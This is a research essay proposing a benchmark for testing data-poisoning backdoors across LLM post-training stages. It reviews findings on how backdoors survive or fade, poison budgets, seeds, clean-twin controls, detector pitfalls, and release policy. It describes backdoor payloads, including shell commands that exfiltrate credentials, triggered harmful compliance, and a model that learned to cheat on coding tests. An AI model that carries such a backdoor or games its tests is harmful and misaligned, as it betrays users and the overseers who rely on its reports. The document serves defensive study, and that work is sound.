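A shared pipeline would have to run the post-training stages in sequence, accept poison at any of them, and save the model after each one. Testing after only one stage isn't enough, because later training can remove a backdoor, leave it intact, or make it work for the first time. The pipeline would also need to train a matching model without the poison for every poisoned one, and repeat the runs enough times to distinguish a real effect from chance.

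### Why testing one stage misleads

Sanderson and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and three Qwen3 models (1.7B, 4B and 8B) to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. They varied the amount of poison in the SFT data and in the preference data, which came from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. They measured the attack success rate (ASR) on 250 harmful requests.

Right after SFT, 90 poisoned examples produced an ASR above 90%, but clean DPO or PPO then removed nearly all of this effect. A benchmark that stopped at SFT would therefore have reported a severe vulnerability that the finished model didn't have.

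The table shows the results for the smallest Qwen3 model after SFT and DPO. The numbers of pairs are based on the assumption that the dataset had about 42,500 pairs, as it did in Rando and Tramèr's experiments.

| Poison in the SFT refusals | Poison in the preference pairs | Total poisoned items | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% (180 examples) | None | Up to 180 | 0% |
| None | 1.5% (about 640 pairs) | About 640 | 92.8% |
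| 0.5% (about 23 examples) | 1% (about 425 pairs) | About 450 | 100% |
| 2% (90 examples) | 0.5% (about 210 pairs) | About 300 | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues add the two percentages and say the last attack had a larger total budget than the one above it, 2.5% against 1.5%. But the percentages refer to datasets of very different sizes. The last attack used about a third fewer items, which could explain why it did worse.

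They call the effects of SFT and DPO poison "additive" because poison at either stage raises the final ASR. In the usual statistical sense the effects are more than additive. SFT poison followed by clean DPO has no effect at all, so if the two effects simply added up, putting some of the poison in the SFT data would be a waste. Researchers can measure the extra effect of combining two stages with

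$$I = a_{11} - a_{10} - a_{01} + a_{00}$$

where $a$ is the ASR, the first subscript is 1 if the SFT data is poisoned, and the second is 1 if the preference data is poisoned. Suppose a model praises Brindle in 1% of triggered answers with no poison, 2% with SFT poison, 3% with preference poison and 80% with both. Then $I$ is 76 percentage points. A benchmark needs all four models to calculate it.

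With PPO, the two kinds of poison were "complementary", because reward-model poison did little except revive an SFT backdoor. The single-attacker illusion therefore describes the PPO results well. It fits DPO less well, because an attacker who poisoned only the preference data could reach 100% with 2% of the pairs.

The order of the stages also matters. When Sanderson and colleagues put a clean DPO stage between poisoned SFT and poisoned PPO, it suppressed the backdoor so thoroughly that the poisoned reward model couldn't restore it. A benchmark that went straight from SFT to PPO would therefore overstate the risk for a developer who runs DPO in between. However, a backdoor planted during DPO persisted into PPO.

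These combined attacks used the same trigger at both stages. When two attackers with different triggers each poisoned one stage of Llama's training, they didn't help each other much. In the DPO version, a clean reward model gave the answers an average score of 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the SFT attacker's trigger and −5.23 with the DPO attacker's. The combined results therefore apply to one attacker with access to two stages, or to attackers who cooperate, and benchmark designers should state which case they assume.

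### Why did one backdoor survive clean training?

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* found almost the opposite. It trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1%, or about 500,000 documents, was poisoned. The models then went through clean SFT, DPO and GRPO to become command-line agents. The payload was a shell command that downloads and runs a script.

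The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's attack success rate after each clean stage, averaged over three seeds. One trigger was an ordinary kind of file path that could appear in a user's own request, and the other was a rare string.

| Trigger | Measure | After SFT | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | At least once in 32 attempts | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| File path | Per attempt | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
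| Rare string | At least once in 32 attempts | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| Rare string | Per attempt | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

Even by the per-attempt measure, the backdoor survived clean DPO and GRPO. Clean models never produced the command, so the poison caused the behavior. The style of the poisoned documents mattered as much as the trigger. A second style, with the same file-path trigger and poison rate, reached only 3.2% in 32 attempts.

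One possible explanation is that harmlessness training acts directly on refusals but not on shell commands. This is only a hypothesis, because the two studies differ in many other ways.

The best evidence comes from *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), which compared four payloads in one pipeline. It poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data for models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters, then applied clean SFT and DPO that included harmlessness data. Three payloads survived: writing gibberish, repeating the user's private prompt, and favoring one product or false fact over another. Compliance with harmful requests did not survive.

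However, the fourth backdoor may never have worked properly. Zhang and colleagues found that its trigger often made the models write incoherent text, and suggest the models may not have been capable enough to learn such a complex behavior. They also couldn't measure most of the attacks before post-training, so it isn't clear how much of the attacks' effect the harmlessness training removed.

A newer study of coding agents shows that clean training can remove much of a shell-command backdoor without harmlessness data. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) took three backdoored models whose payload was a command that sends a credentials file to an outside server, and trained them on clean coding tasks with SFT and then GRPO.

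| Model size | Before clean training | After clean SFT | After clean GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Each figure comes from 100 test cases, so the changes during GRPO amount to one case at most. SFT did nearly all the work. Zhan and colleagues explain this with an approximation for one small step of clean training:

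$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}(\theta-\eta g_{\text{clean}}) \approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}(\theta) - \eta\, g_{\text{bd}}\cdot g_{\text{clean}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}$ is the loss on triggered examples of the payload, which is low when the backdoor is strong. $g_{\text{bd}}$ is its gradient, $g_{\text{clean}}$ is the gradient of the loss on clean data, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their product is negative, and each training step on clean data raises the backdoor's loss. The product was negative for all three models on clean coding data.

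This suggests a broader version of the hypothesis, that later training weakens a backdoor when it trains the kind of output that the payload replaces. Refusal training and training on ordinary coding tasks would both be examples. But the results in *Agentic Backdoors* don't fit this version well, because its clean SFT data included more than 40,000 examples of shell commands and a strong backdoor still remained. The half a million poisoned documents may have made that backdoor harder to remove.

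The amount of clean training is another possible explanation. Both studies ran DPO on harmlessness pairs from HH-RLHF, but Sanderson and colleagues would have made about 2,700 updates to the model's weights if they used the full dataset. *Agentic Backdoors* made about 220, at a fifth of the learning rate. Its DPO stage might have changed the weights too little to remove any backdoor.

For a direct test, researchers would plant two backdoors with the same trigger and similar starting ASRs in copies of one model. To keep the payloads harmless, they could first teach the model to refuse questions about the secret recipe for Brindle coffee. One backdoor would make it reveal a made-up recipe, and the other would make it run a shell command that prints "Brindle". Each model would then go through clean DPO on one of three equal-sized sets of preference pairs, none containing the trigger.

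| Clean preference pairs | Recipe backdoor, if the hypothesis is right | Command backdoor, if the hypothesis is right |
|---|---|---|
| Favor refusing to reveal the recipe | Disappears | Survives |
| Favor the normal shell command for a task | Survives | Survives under the narrow version, disappears under the broad one |
| Favor better answers on unrelated topics | Survives | Survives |

If all three sets removed both backdoors, the amount of training would be the better explanation. With a clean twin and five seeds, the test takes 15 SFT runs and 45 DPO runs. At two GPU-hours per run, the total is 120 GPU-hours, or five days on one GPU.

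### Models and training recipe

The pipeline needs open base models at several sizes, along with the data and code for every later stage. *Olmo 3* comes closest. It releases the data, training code, logs and checkpoints for each stage at 7 and 32 billion parameters. It also includes a version that goes straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which would let researchers poison the reinforcement learning stage without any influence from supervised fine-tuning.

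*WildTrace* (2026), which studies how to detect what a model trained on, repeated Olmo's SFT, DPO and GRPO stages at 7 billion parameters with the open data. It started the DPO and GRPO runs from the released Olmo checkpoints rather than from its own models. This shows that outsiders can run each stage, but a poisoning benchmark would still need to check that rerunning the full sequence produces a normal model.

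Olmo 3 has some gaps as a basis for a benchmark:

- It has no model smaller than 7 billion parameters. The older OLMo 2 family has models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion, and *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists released checkpoints after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning for all four. Comparisons between sizes should stay within one family.
- Its recipe uses DPO, so a benchmark would have to add a reward model and PPO as a separate branch after SFT.
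- The SFT stage for its chat model starts from the SFT version of its reasoning model, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). A benchmark that starts from the base model would therefore skip a stage.
- Closed GPT models wrote some of the SFT answers and judged some of the preference pairs. Anyone testing a compromised judge would have to replace that judge with an open one.

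A second recipe would show whether the results depend on the order of stages. Apertus 1.5, an open model with 8 billion parameters, goes through reinforcement learning before DPO, and *Represented but misread* (2026) used its released checkpoints from every stage.

Each stage then needs a place for the poison and a list of what to save.

| Stage | What the attacker can replace | What to save, besides the model |
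|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The base model | Its source and exact version |
| SFT | Examples or agent trajectories | Every example, in training order |
| DPO | Labels, text or the AI judge | Every pair, with clean and poisoned labels |
| Reward model and PPO | Preference pairs or the finished reward model | Sampled answers and their scores |
| GRPO | Tasks, answer keys or the verifier | Sampled answers and their rewards |

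The pipeline should be able to start from a backdoored base model that someone else has trained. Pretraining the 4-billion-parameter model in *Agentic Backdoors* took about 1,730 GPU-hours, compared with about 100 for all its later stages. Zhang and colleagues planned to release 105 checkpoints that could serve as starting points, covering seven poisoning settings, five sizes and three training stages.

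### Fixed data order and the clean twin

The order of the training data can affect how well a backdoor works and how long it lasts. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacks needed more poisoned samples when many of them fell in the same batch, the group of examples a model processes before each update. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data to learn the backdoor. They also created three backdoors that differed only in how they had mixed the poison into the data. All three worked almost perfectly at first but faded at different speeds during clean training.

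The benchmark should publish the exact order of examples for each seed, along with the software versions, ideally in a container that anyone can run. Like *Answering in the User's Variety*, it should identify models by snapshot hash, a code that changes if any file changes. For PPO and GRPO, the benchmark can fix only the order of the prompts, because the policy generates the answers.

To train the clean twin, researchers should replace each poisoned item with its original version instead of deleting it. Both models then make the same number of updates and see everything else in the same order. The twin also has to go through the same later training stages as the poisoned model, because clean training alone can change refusal rates and tool use.

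### How to state the poison budget

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, to write gibberish after a trigger. One hundred poisoned documents weren't enough, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's.

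They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack success rate for a given number of poisoned examples. But they added only harmless requests. They always included as many refusals of harmful requests as poisoned examples, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a developer added thousands more refusals.

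Whether 250 documents are enough also depends on the payload. *Agentic Backdoors* found that 250 documents had no effect in any of the five combinations of model and trigger it tested. Even with the count fixed at 50,000, results for the rare-string trigger varied widely. Each row below is a single training run.

| Model size | Training tokens | Poisoned share | ASR after GRPO, at least once in 32 attempts |
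|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

The middle model's result was higher than in any of the three main runs at that size, even though those runs used ten times as many poisoned documents. That could be chance, but neither the number nor the share of poisoned documents predicts these results well.

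Clean data can make poison more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a copy of Qwen3-8B instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. The lists contained no German, and an ordinary copy of the model trained on them alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 similar lists written for other users without those instructions, the trained model answered in German on 72% of prompts containing the first user's name and never did so for other users.

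The longer training doesn't explain this, because training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps still had no effect. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model needs the clean lists as a contrast to learn whether the trait goes with the name or with the task of continuing a list. In a dataset fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect peaked at 59% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and disappeared when all of them were, so a pilot study using only poisoned lists would have missed it.

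A budget should include the count and share of poisoned items, the number of clean examples of the same task without the trigger, and the number of times the model trains on each item. The number of clean examples matters most when a benchmark compares budgets, because replacing clean examples with poisoned ones changes two quantities at once. It is better to keep the clean data fixed and add poison, using unrelated examples to keep the length of training equal across budgets.

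The same count is a very different share at each stage. The table uses the sizes of Olmo 3's datasets for its 7-billion-parameter chat model, as given in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*

| Stage | Clean items | 250 poisoned items as a share |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | About 2.2 million examples | 0.011% |
| DPO | About 260,000 pairs | 0.10% |
| Reinforcement learning | About 105,000 prompts | 0.24% |

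An attacker limited to 0.1% of each dataset could poison about 2,200 SFT examples but only 105 reinforcement learning prompts. A benchmark that lets the attacker poison the same percentage of data at every stage will tend to make SFT look more vulnerable.

### How many seeds?

Three seeds are often too few. In *Agentic Backdoors*, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's results after GRPO with the file-path trigger ranged from 24% to 84% across three seeds. That range implies a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points and a 95% margin of error of 74 points on the average, which is too wide to be useful. With the same standard deviation, five seeds would give a margin of 37 points and ten seeds would give 21. The 4-billion-parameter model varied much less, so three seeds gave a margin of 11 points.

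Five seeds is a sensible starting point, with more for any comparison where the runs disagree. Pairing each poisoned model with a clean model trained with the same seed won't help much when the clean model's attack success rate is always zero, as it was here, because all the variation comes from the poisoned runs.

### A cheap tier and a full tier

Testing every combination of clean and poisoned stages takes fewer runs than it might seem, because models can share their early stages. One clean SFT model, for example, can be the starting point for both a clean and a poisoned DPO run. With two payloads, each seed needs 3 SFT models: one clean and one for each payload. It then needs 7 DPO models and 15 GRPO models. The general formula for the number of models after stage $k$ is

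$$1 + P(2^k-1)$$

where $P$ is the number of payloads. The 1 is the model that has been clean throughout, which all the payloads share.

The **low-compute tier** would use the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 with a reduced dataset, SFT followed by DPO and GRPO, two harmless payloads and five seeds. One payload should conflict with something the model learns from clean training, as the recipe backdoor does, and the other should not.

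The **full tier** would use the models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. It would add a second branch from SFT to a reward model and PPO. In that branch, each seed needs 3 reward models and 7 PPO runs.

| Runs | Cheap tier | Full tier |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15 | 45 |
| DPO | 35 | 105 |
| GRPO | 75 | 225 |
| Reward model | 0 | 45 |
| PPO | 0 | 105 |
| Total | 125 | 525 |
| Approximate GPU-hours | 3,100 | 30,000 |

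The GPU-hours are rough estimates for datasets about as large as those in *Agentic Backdoors*, where training the 1.7-billion-parameter model took 38 GPU-hours of SFT, 3 of DPO and 32 of GRPO. The estimates for the larger models are the times for its 4-billion-parameter model, scaled up in proportion to size. Training a reward model is assumed to take as many GPU-hours as a DPO run, and PPO as many as GRPO. On that basis, the cheap tier would take 16 days on eight GPUs, and the full tier 19 days on 64. Reinforcement learning accounts for most of the GPU-hours in both.

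Both tiers use one poison budget. Testing two more budgets on the smallest model would add 300 runs and about 7,400 GPU-hours to the full tier. Testing them on all three model sizes would add 900 runs and about 51,000 GPU-hours.

Neither tier would run Olmo 3's complete recipe. One SFT run for its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model used 256 GPUs for 36 hours, or about 9,200 GPU-hours, and the extended reinforcement learning run took another 113,000. One or two runs at that scale would be a useful check on the full tier's main findings, but almost no one could run five seeds of every combination.

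### What small models can't show

A negative result in the low-compute tier would be weak evidence about larger models. In Sanderson and colleagues' study, the combined SFT and reward-model attack failed on the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 even with 10% of the reward model's pairs poisoned. It succeeded on the larger models at 5%, so a team that tested only the smallest model would have concluded that PPO was safe.

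A trend across small models is also a poor basis for predicting how large ones will behave. *Agentic Backdoors* reports that ASR rose with model size throughout its main experiments and expects frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. But its single runs with 50,000 documents don't follow that pattern, and its largest model had only 4 billion parameters. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, the 30-billion-parameter model kept less of its backdoor than the 7-billion-parameter one.

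Small models are also weak agents. Before any training, the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models in Zhan and colleagues' study solved none of the 300 software tasks in SWE-bench Lite, and after all the training they solved 7% and 9%. Experiments on such models can show whether they issue a harmful command, but not whether they could carry out a multi-step attack. The 30-billion-parameter model solved 34% of the tasks before the researchers planted the backdoor and 7% afterward. Few developers would adopt a model so badly damaged, so the backdoor's survival in it is weak evidence about a realistic attack.

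The reduced datasets also shorten the clean training stages. Clean training tends to weaken backdoors gradually, so the pipeline will probably leave more of a backdoor in place than a real developer's training would. Researchers could estimate this effect by doubling the length of the clean stages for a few models and measuring the ASR again.

Experiments in the low-compute tier could still show that two stages interact, that a defense fails, or that a metric misses a backdoor, because one clear example is enough for each. They couldn't establish the smallest number of poisoned items that would work on a frontier model, or show that a training recipe is safe.

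## Should poisoned models be released, and with what ground truth?

Researchers should release poisoned models openly when the payload is harmless, with a clean twin and a full record of how they made each model. Without a release, everyone who wants to test a defense has to repeat the training first. The full tier of the proposed pipeline would take about 30,000 GPU-hours, but its 525 models would need only about 7.4 terabytes of storage, and the cheap tier's 125 models would fit in 250 gigabytes.

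Repeating the training wouldn't produce the same poisoned models. *Agentic Backdoors* found that a backdoor's success rate can vary widely between random seeds, so two teams that trained their own copies could be testing their defenses on backdoors of very different strengths.

### The 2024 competition

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find the triggers of backdoored chatbots. The organizers used Rando and Tramèr's attack to backdoor five copies of LLaMA-2 7B, each with a different trigger that made the model comply with harmful requests. They released the models, 42,500 preference pairs, starter code, and a clean reward model that scored how safe an answer was. They kept about 2,300 test prompts private.

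Each team submitted one string per model. The organizers added it to every test prompt, scored the answers with the clean reward model, and summed the five averages. A lower total meant more harmful answers. The last column of the table shows how much of the true triggers' effect each entry achieved.

| Strings added to the prompts | Total score | Share of the true triggers' effect |
|---|---|---|
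| None | 12.0 | 0% |
| True triggers | −37.7 | 100% |
| First place | −33.4 | 91% |
| Second place | −29.7 | 84% |
| Third place | −20.4 | 65% |

The second-place entrant found one trigger exactly and all of another except its final punctuation mark. The winning team scored higher overall, but a high score didn't always mean finding the trigger. On one model, the winning string shared no tokens with the true trigger and still produced more harmful answers.

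That string may have been an ordinary jailbreak that would also work on a clean model. The scoring used only poisoned models, so it couldn't show this. Even random strings lowered the first model's average score from 2.8 to −0.5, more than a fifth of the true trigger's effect.

The two best entries also relied on comparing the five models. All five started from the same base model, so the tokens whose internal representations differed most between models were likely to be part of a trigger. For four of the models, this let the winners narrow 32,000 possible tokens to between 33 and 62. Rando and colleagues point out that a real defender is unlikely to have such a set of sibling models. They also poisoned 25% of the data, five times as much as the attack needed, which may have made the triggers easier to find.

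Other researchers have since reused the models. NIST used one to study how a trigger changes a model's attention to different words. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested a detector on two others, which they describe as poisoned through DPO, though the organizers had used RLHF. The mistake is small, but it would matter to anyone comparing how well detectors work on different training stages. A standard record attached to each model would make such mistakes less likely.

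### What TrojAI learned about test design

TrojAI was a much larger program run by IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence community. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the program's test team built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models covered images, text, reinforcement learning and cybersecurity.

In a typical round, the team divided the models into three sets. It published the training set with the answers and kept the test set on a server that ran the competitors' detectors. It used a hidden holdout set to check whether competitors had tuned their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions.

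Only 194 of the TrojAI models, or 1%, were large language models, and the largest had 9 billion parameters. Reese and colleagues say they had little opportunity to study weaknesses introduced during instruction tuning or RLHF. TrojAI is therefore more useful as a guide to building a test than as a source of models for the neglected threat surfaces.

In a language-model round in April 2024, four teams achieved a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0. ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. But the test had only 12 models, and their backdoors were unusually easy to find. The triggers and responses were fixed phrases, and a model given the first word of a trigger often completed the rest.

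Every backdoor in that round also had to work more than 95% of the time, so the round didn't test detectors on less reliable ones. When researchers tried the four detectors on 12 models with such backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier question-answering round, however, weaker backdoors lowered the typical detector's ROC-AUC by less than 0.05.

The test team later built a subtler payload, in which the model answers the question correctly and then advertises a fictional product. The models also invented new advertisements to suit the question. No detector reached a ROC-AUC of 0.6 in the October 2024 round, which probably used payloads of this kind, so a harmless payload can evidently make a difficult test.

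TrojAI also kept 28,235 models that were surplus or had missed the entry requirements, which let researchers test the detectors on weaker backdoors. A benchmark should release its weak and failed backdoors too, clearly labeled, because testing only on strong ones will make detectors look better than they are.

Detectors also mistook faults in some clean models for backdoors, when those models were poorly trained or had learned misleading shortcuts from their data. Detectors tended to do worse outside the round they were built for. In the image rounds, one team's detector did well on models from its own round but poorly on those from the rounds before and after.

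### The record for one checkpoint

Each released checkpoint needs a record that lets others check the backdoor and reconstruct the poison. The example below describes an invented model that praises the coffee brand Brindle because of an altered verifier.

| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The exact condition, and near misses that shouldn't activate it | Questions about breakfast, but not lunch |
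| Payload | The behavior, and the program that detects it | Praise for Brindle |
| Stage | Where the poison entered, and all the stages before and after it | GRPO, after clean SFT and DPO |
| Altered items | Every poisoned item beside its original | Both versions of the verifier, and the answers they scored differently |
| Budget | Number and share of altered items | 400 of 64,000 rewards, or 0.6% |
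| Seed | Random seed, data order and software versions | Seed 3, with a saved container |
| Measured rates | ASR and false trigger rate, with the number of prompts | 61% of 1,000 prompts with the trigger, 2% of 1,000 without |
| Clean twin | Its identifier, and the same two rates | 3% with the trigger, 2% without |

The trigger effect here is (61 − 2) − (3 − 2), or 58 percentage points.

The rates must come from tests of the finished checkpoint, because poisoned training doesn't always produce a working backdoor, as some of ToxScreen's models showed. If a trigger has no measurable effect, the benchmark should label the model "poisoned, inactive". Labeling it "backdoored" would penalize detectors for missing a backdoor that doesn't exist, and "clean" would hide the poisoning of its training data.

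The record should be a machine-readable file that includes a hash of the weights. People often copy and rename models, and the hash would let anyone match an exact copy to its record.

### Why the clean twin matters after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can produce behavior that looks planted when nobody planted it. Suppose a model does worse on coding tasks framed as safety research than on matched tasks framed as capabilities research. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and the developer can't find the cause.

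An outside auditor could easily mistake this gap for a backdoor triggered by safety research, especially if they compared the model with an older one that showed no gap. To test for poisoning, the auditor would need a second model trained the same way but without the suspected poison. If the second model had the same gap, the poison couldn't be the explanation.

Haselhorst and colleagues had a similar problem. Their detector fine-tunes a clean public model to imitate a suspect model's internal activations on ordinary prompts, then looks for other prompts on which the two models still differ. They tried it on a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests. Of the 518 groups of prompts they used, the group about automated grading ranked first.

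But nearly all of that model's later training was on graded tasks. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that they can't easily separate a hidden tendency to cheat from the general effect of running GRPO on such tasks. An otherwise identical model, trained with GRPO on the same tasks but with tests it couldn't cheat on, would help separate the two. If the detector gave both models equally high scores, it would be responding to the training topic.

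One clean twin may not be enough for a model trained with reinforcement learning, because two clean runs can diverge by chance. Several clean runs with different seeds would show how much ordinary models vary, and they could serve as twins for every poisoned model trained with the same recipe.

### When a detector learns the pool instead of the backdoor

A detector trained on a pool of models can succeed by learning any difference between the clean and backdoored groups. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024), for instance, trains a simple classifier on the weights of many models, including TrojAI's. The classifier is convenient because it needs neither knowledge of the trigger nor the models' outputs, but its score alone can't show whether it has found signs of a backdoor or some other difference in how the two groups were trained.

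*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this problem could be. Its pool contains 114 checkpoints backdoored by direct weight editing and 103 unedited public ones. All 114 come from just three base models, each with two types of trigger and 19 versions of each type. The clean group includes the three base models and many unrelated ones.

A detector could score very well on these checkpoints without testing for backdoors at all. If it only recognized those three base models and labeled every version of them backdoored, it would catch all 114 backdoored checkpoints. It would wrongly flag only 3 of the 103 clean ones (2.9%), provided no other clean checkpoint resembled the three base models.

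The real detector had a higher error rate than that. The table compares it with two AI models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which inspected one checkpoint at a time.

| Method | Backdoored checkpoints caught | Clean checkpoints wrongly flagged | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained detector | 91.4% (32 of 35) | 9.7% (3 of 31) | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% of 114 | 1.0% of 103 | 27.2% of backdoored, 99.0% of clean |
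| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% of 114 | 1.9% of 103 | 2.6% of backdoored, 4.9% of clean |

Zeng, Severi and colleagues split the pool randomly by checkpoint rather than by base model, so the detector had almost certainly trained on close relatives of the backdoored models in its test. The results therefore don't show how well it would work on a fourth base model. The test was also small, so even if the checkpoints were independent, the 95% intervals would be about 77% to 98% for the share of backdoored models caught and 2% to 26% for the share of clean models flagged.

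The detector probably didn't rely only on recognizing base models, because its five measurements look for unusual weights of the kind these edits leave behind. The AI auditors' results are better evidence that the edits are visible. Each auditor examined every checkpoint in a fresh session without seeing the other checkpoints, so neither could learn what the models in each group had in common. Astra's low false alarm rate means little, since it declined to judge nearly every clean model. Opus correctly identified 93% of the clean models but called 41% of the backdoored ones clean.

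A better pool would include a clean twin for every backdoored model, and researchers would keep each pair together when splitting the pool into training and test sets. Some base models, triggers and payloads should appear only in the test set. With three base models, researchers could train the detector on two and test it on the third, repeating this until each has been the test model. The clean group should also include harmlessly modified versions of the same base models, or a detector could learn to flag any modified model.

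The benchmark can then check how often a detector gives the backdoored model a higher score than its twin. Guessing would be right half the time, and recognizing the base model wouldn't help. But the detector must score each model separately, because if it sees both together, it can compare siblings as the competition winners did, which a real defender usually can't do.

### Open release, restricted access or a hidden server?

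Rando and colleagues released models that could produce harmful text, but users had to agree to use them only for research. They argued that a model as small as LLaMA-2 7B could give little help with illegal activities and that similar information was already online. This argument was reasonable for their models but is weaker for more capable ones.

The case for releasing poisoned models is weaker for agents that can act on a user's computer. Reese and colleagues describe attackers who download a public model, add a backdoor and upload it again under a similar name. Releasing an agent with a harmful backdoor would save them most of the work. If the backdoor only makes the agent add a Brindle tasting to a calendar, a malicious copy would be a nuisance at worst.

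Haselhorst and colleagues released their code but withheld their harmful models and the data containing the triggers. One model wrote sexist content, and another took a manipulative romantic tone with users in emotional distress. Withholding the models was sensible, but it limits scientific scrutiny. The researchers warn that backdoors they trained themselves may be easier to detect than others, and nobody outside the team can test a rival detector on the withheld models.

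| Option | What other researchers can do | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Open release with harmless payloads | Run any test and study every failure | Results may not apply to harmful payloads |
| Restricted access | The same, once approved | Staff time, delays, and no control over copies after download |
| Hidden test server | Submit a detector and receive a score | GPUs, secure software, and little chance to study failures |

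A drawback of harmless payloads is that safety training may affect them less than harmful ones. Payloads that only look harmful, such as deleting a decoy file, reduce this problem. Researchers could check for any remaining difference using a few models with truly harmful payloads, kept under restricted access. The poisoned data for those models needs at least as much protection as the weights, because someone could use it to plant the same backdoor in a stronger model.

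A hidden server prevents competitors from inspecting the test models by hand or training on them, but it takes a lot of work to run. In TrojAI, competitors had to package their detectors to run without supervision. The test team ran this untrusted code on isolated virtual machines without internet access, and teams could submit only about once every 12 hours. Debugging was slow because competitors had to wait for the server to run their code and return the logs.

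Language models would increase the compute such a server needs. TrojAI's October 2024 test set had 136 language models. If a detector needed one GPU-hour per model, a single entry would occupy all four GPUs the server later had for 34 hours.

The hidden test seemed to limit overfitting. In the image round the team examined most closely, detectors often did better on the public training models than on the hidden ones, but no better on the test set than on the holdout set. There was no sign that competitors had learned the test set through repeated submissions.

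Organizers should probably release most of the harmless models openly with complete records, and keep a smaller set, with different base models and triggers, on a hidden server. They could publish a hash of each hidden record at the start, so that anyone could later confirm the answers hadn't changed. When a round ends, they should release its hidden models and records too. Otherwise, nobody can use them once the server's funding runs out.
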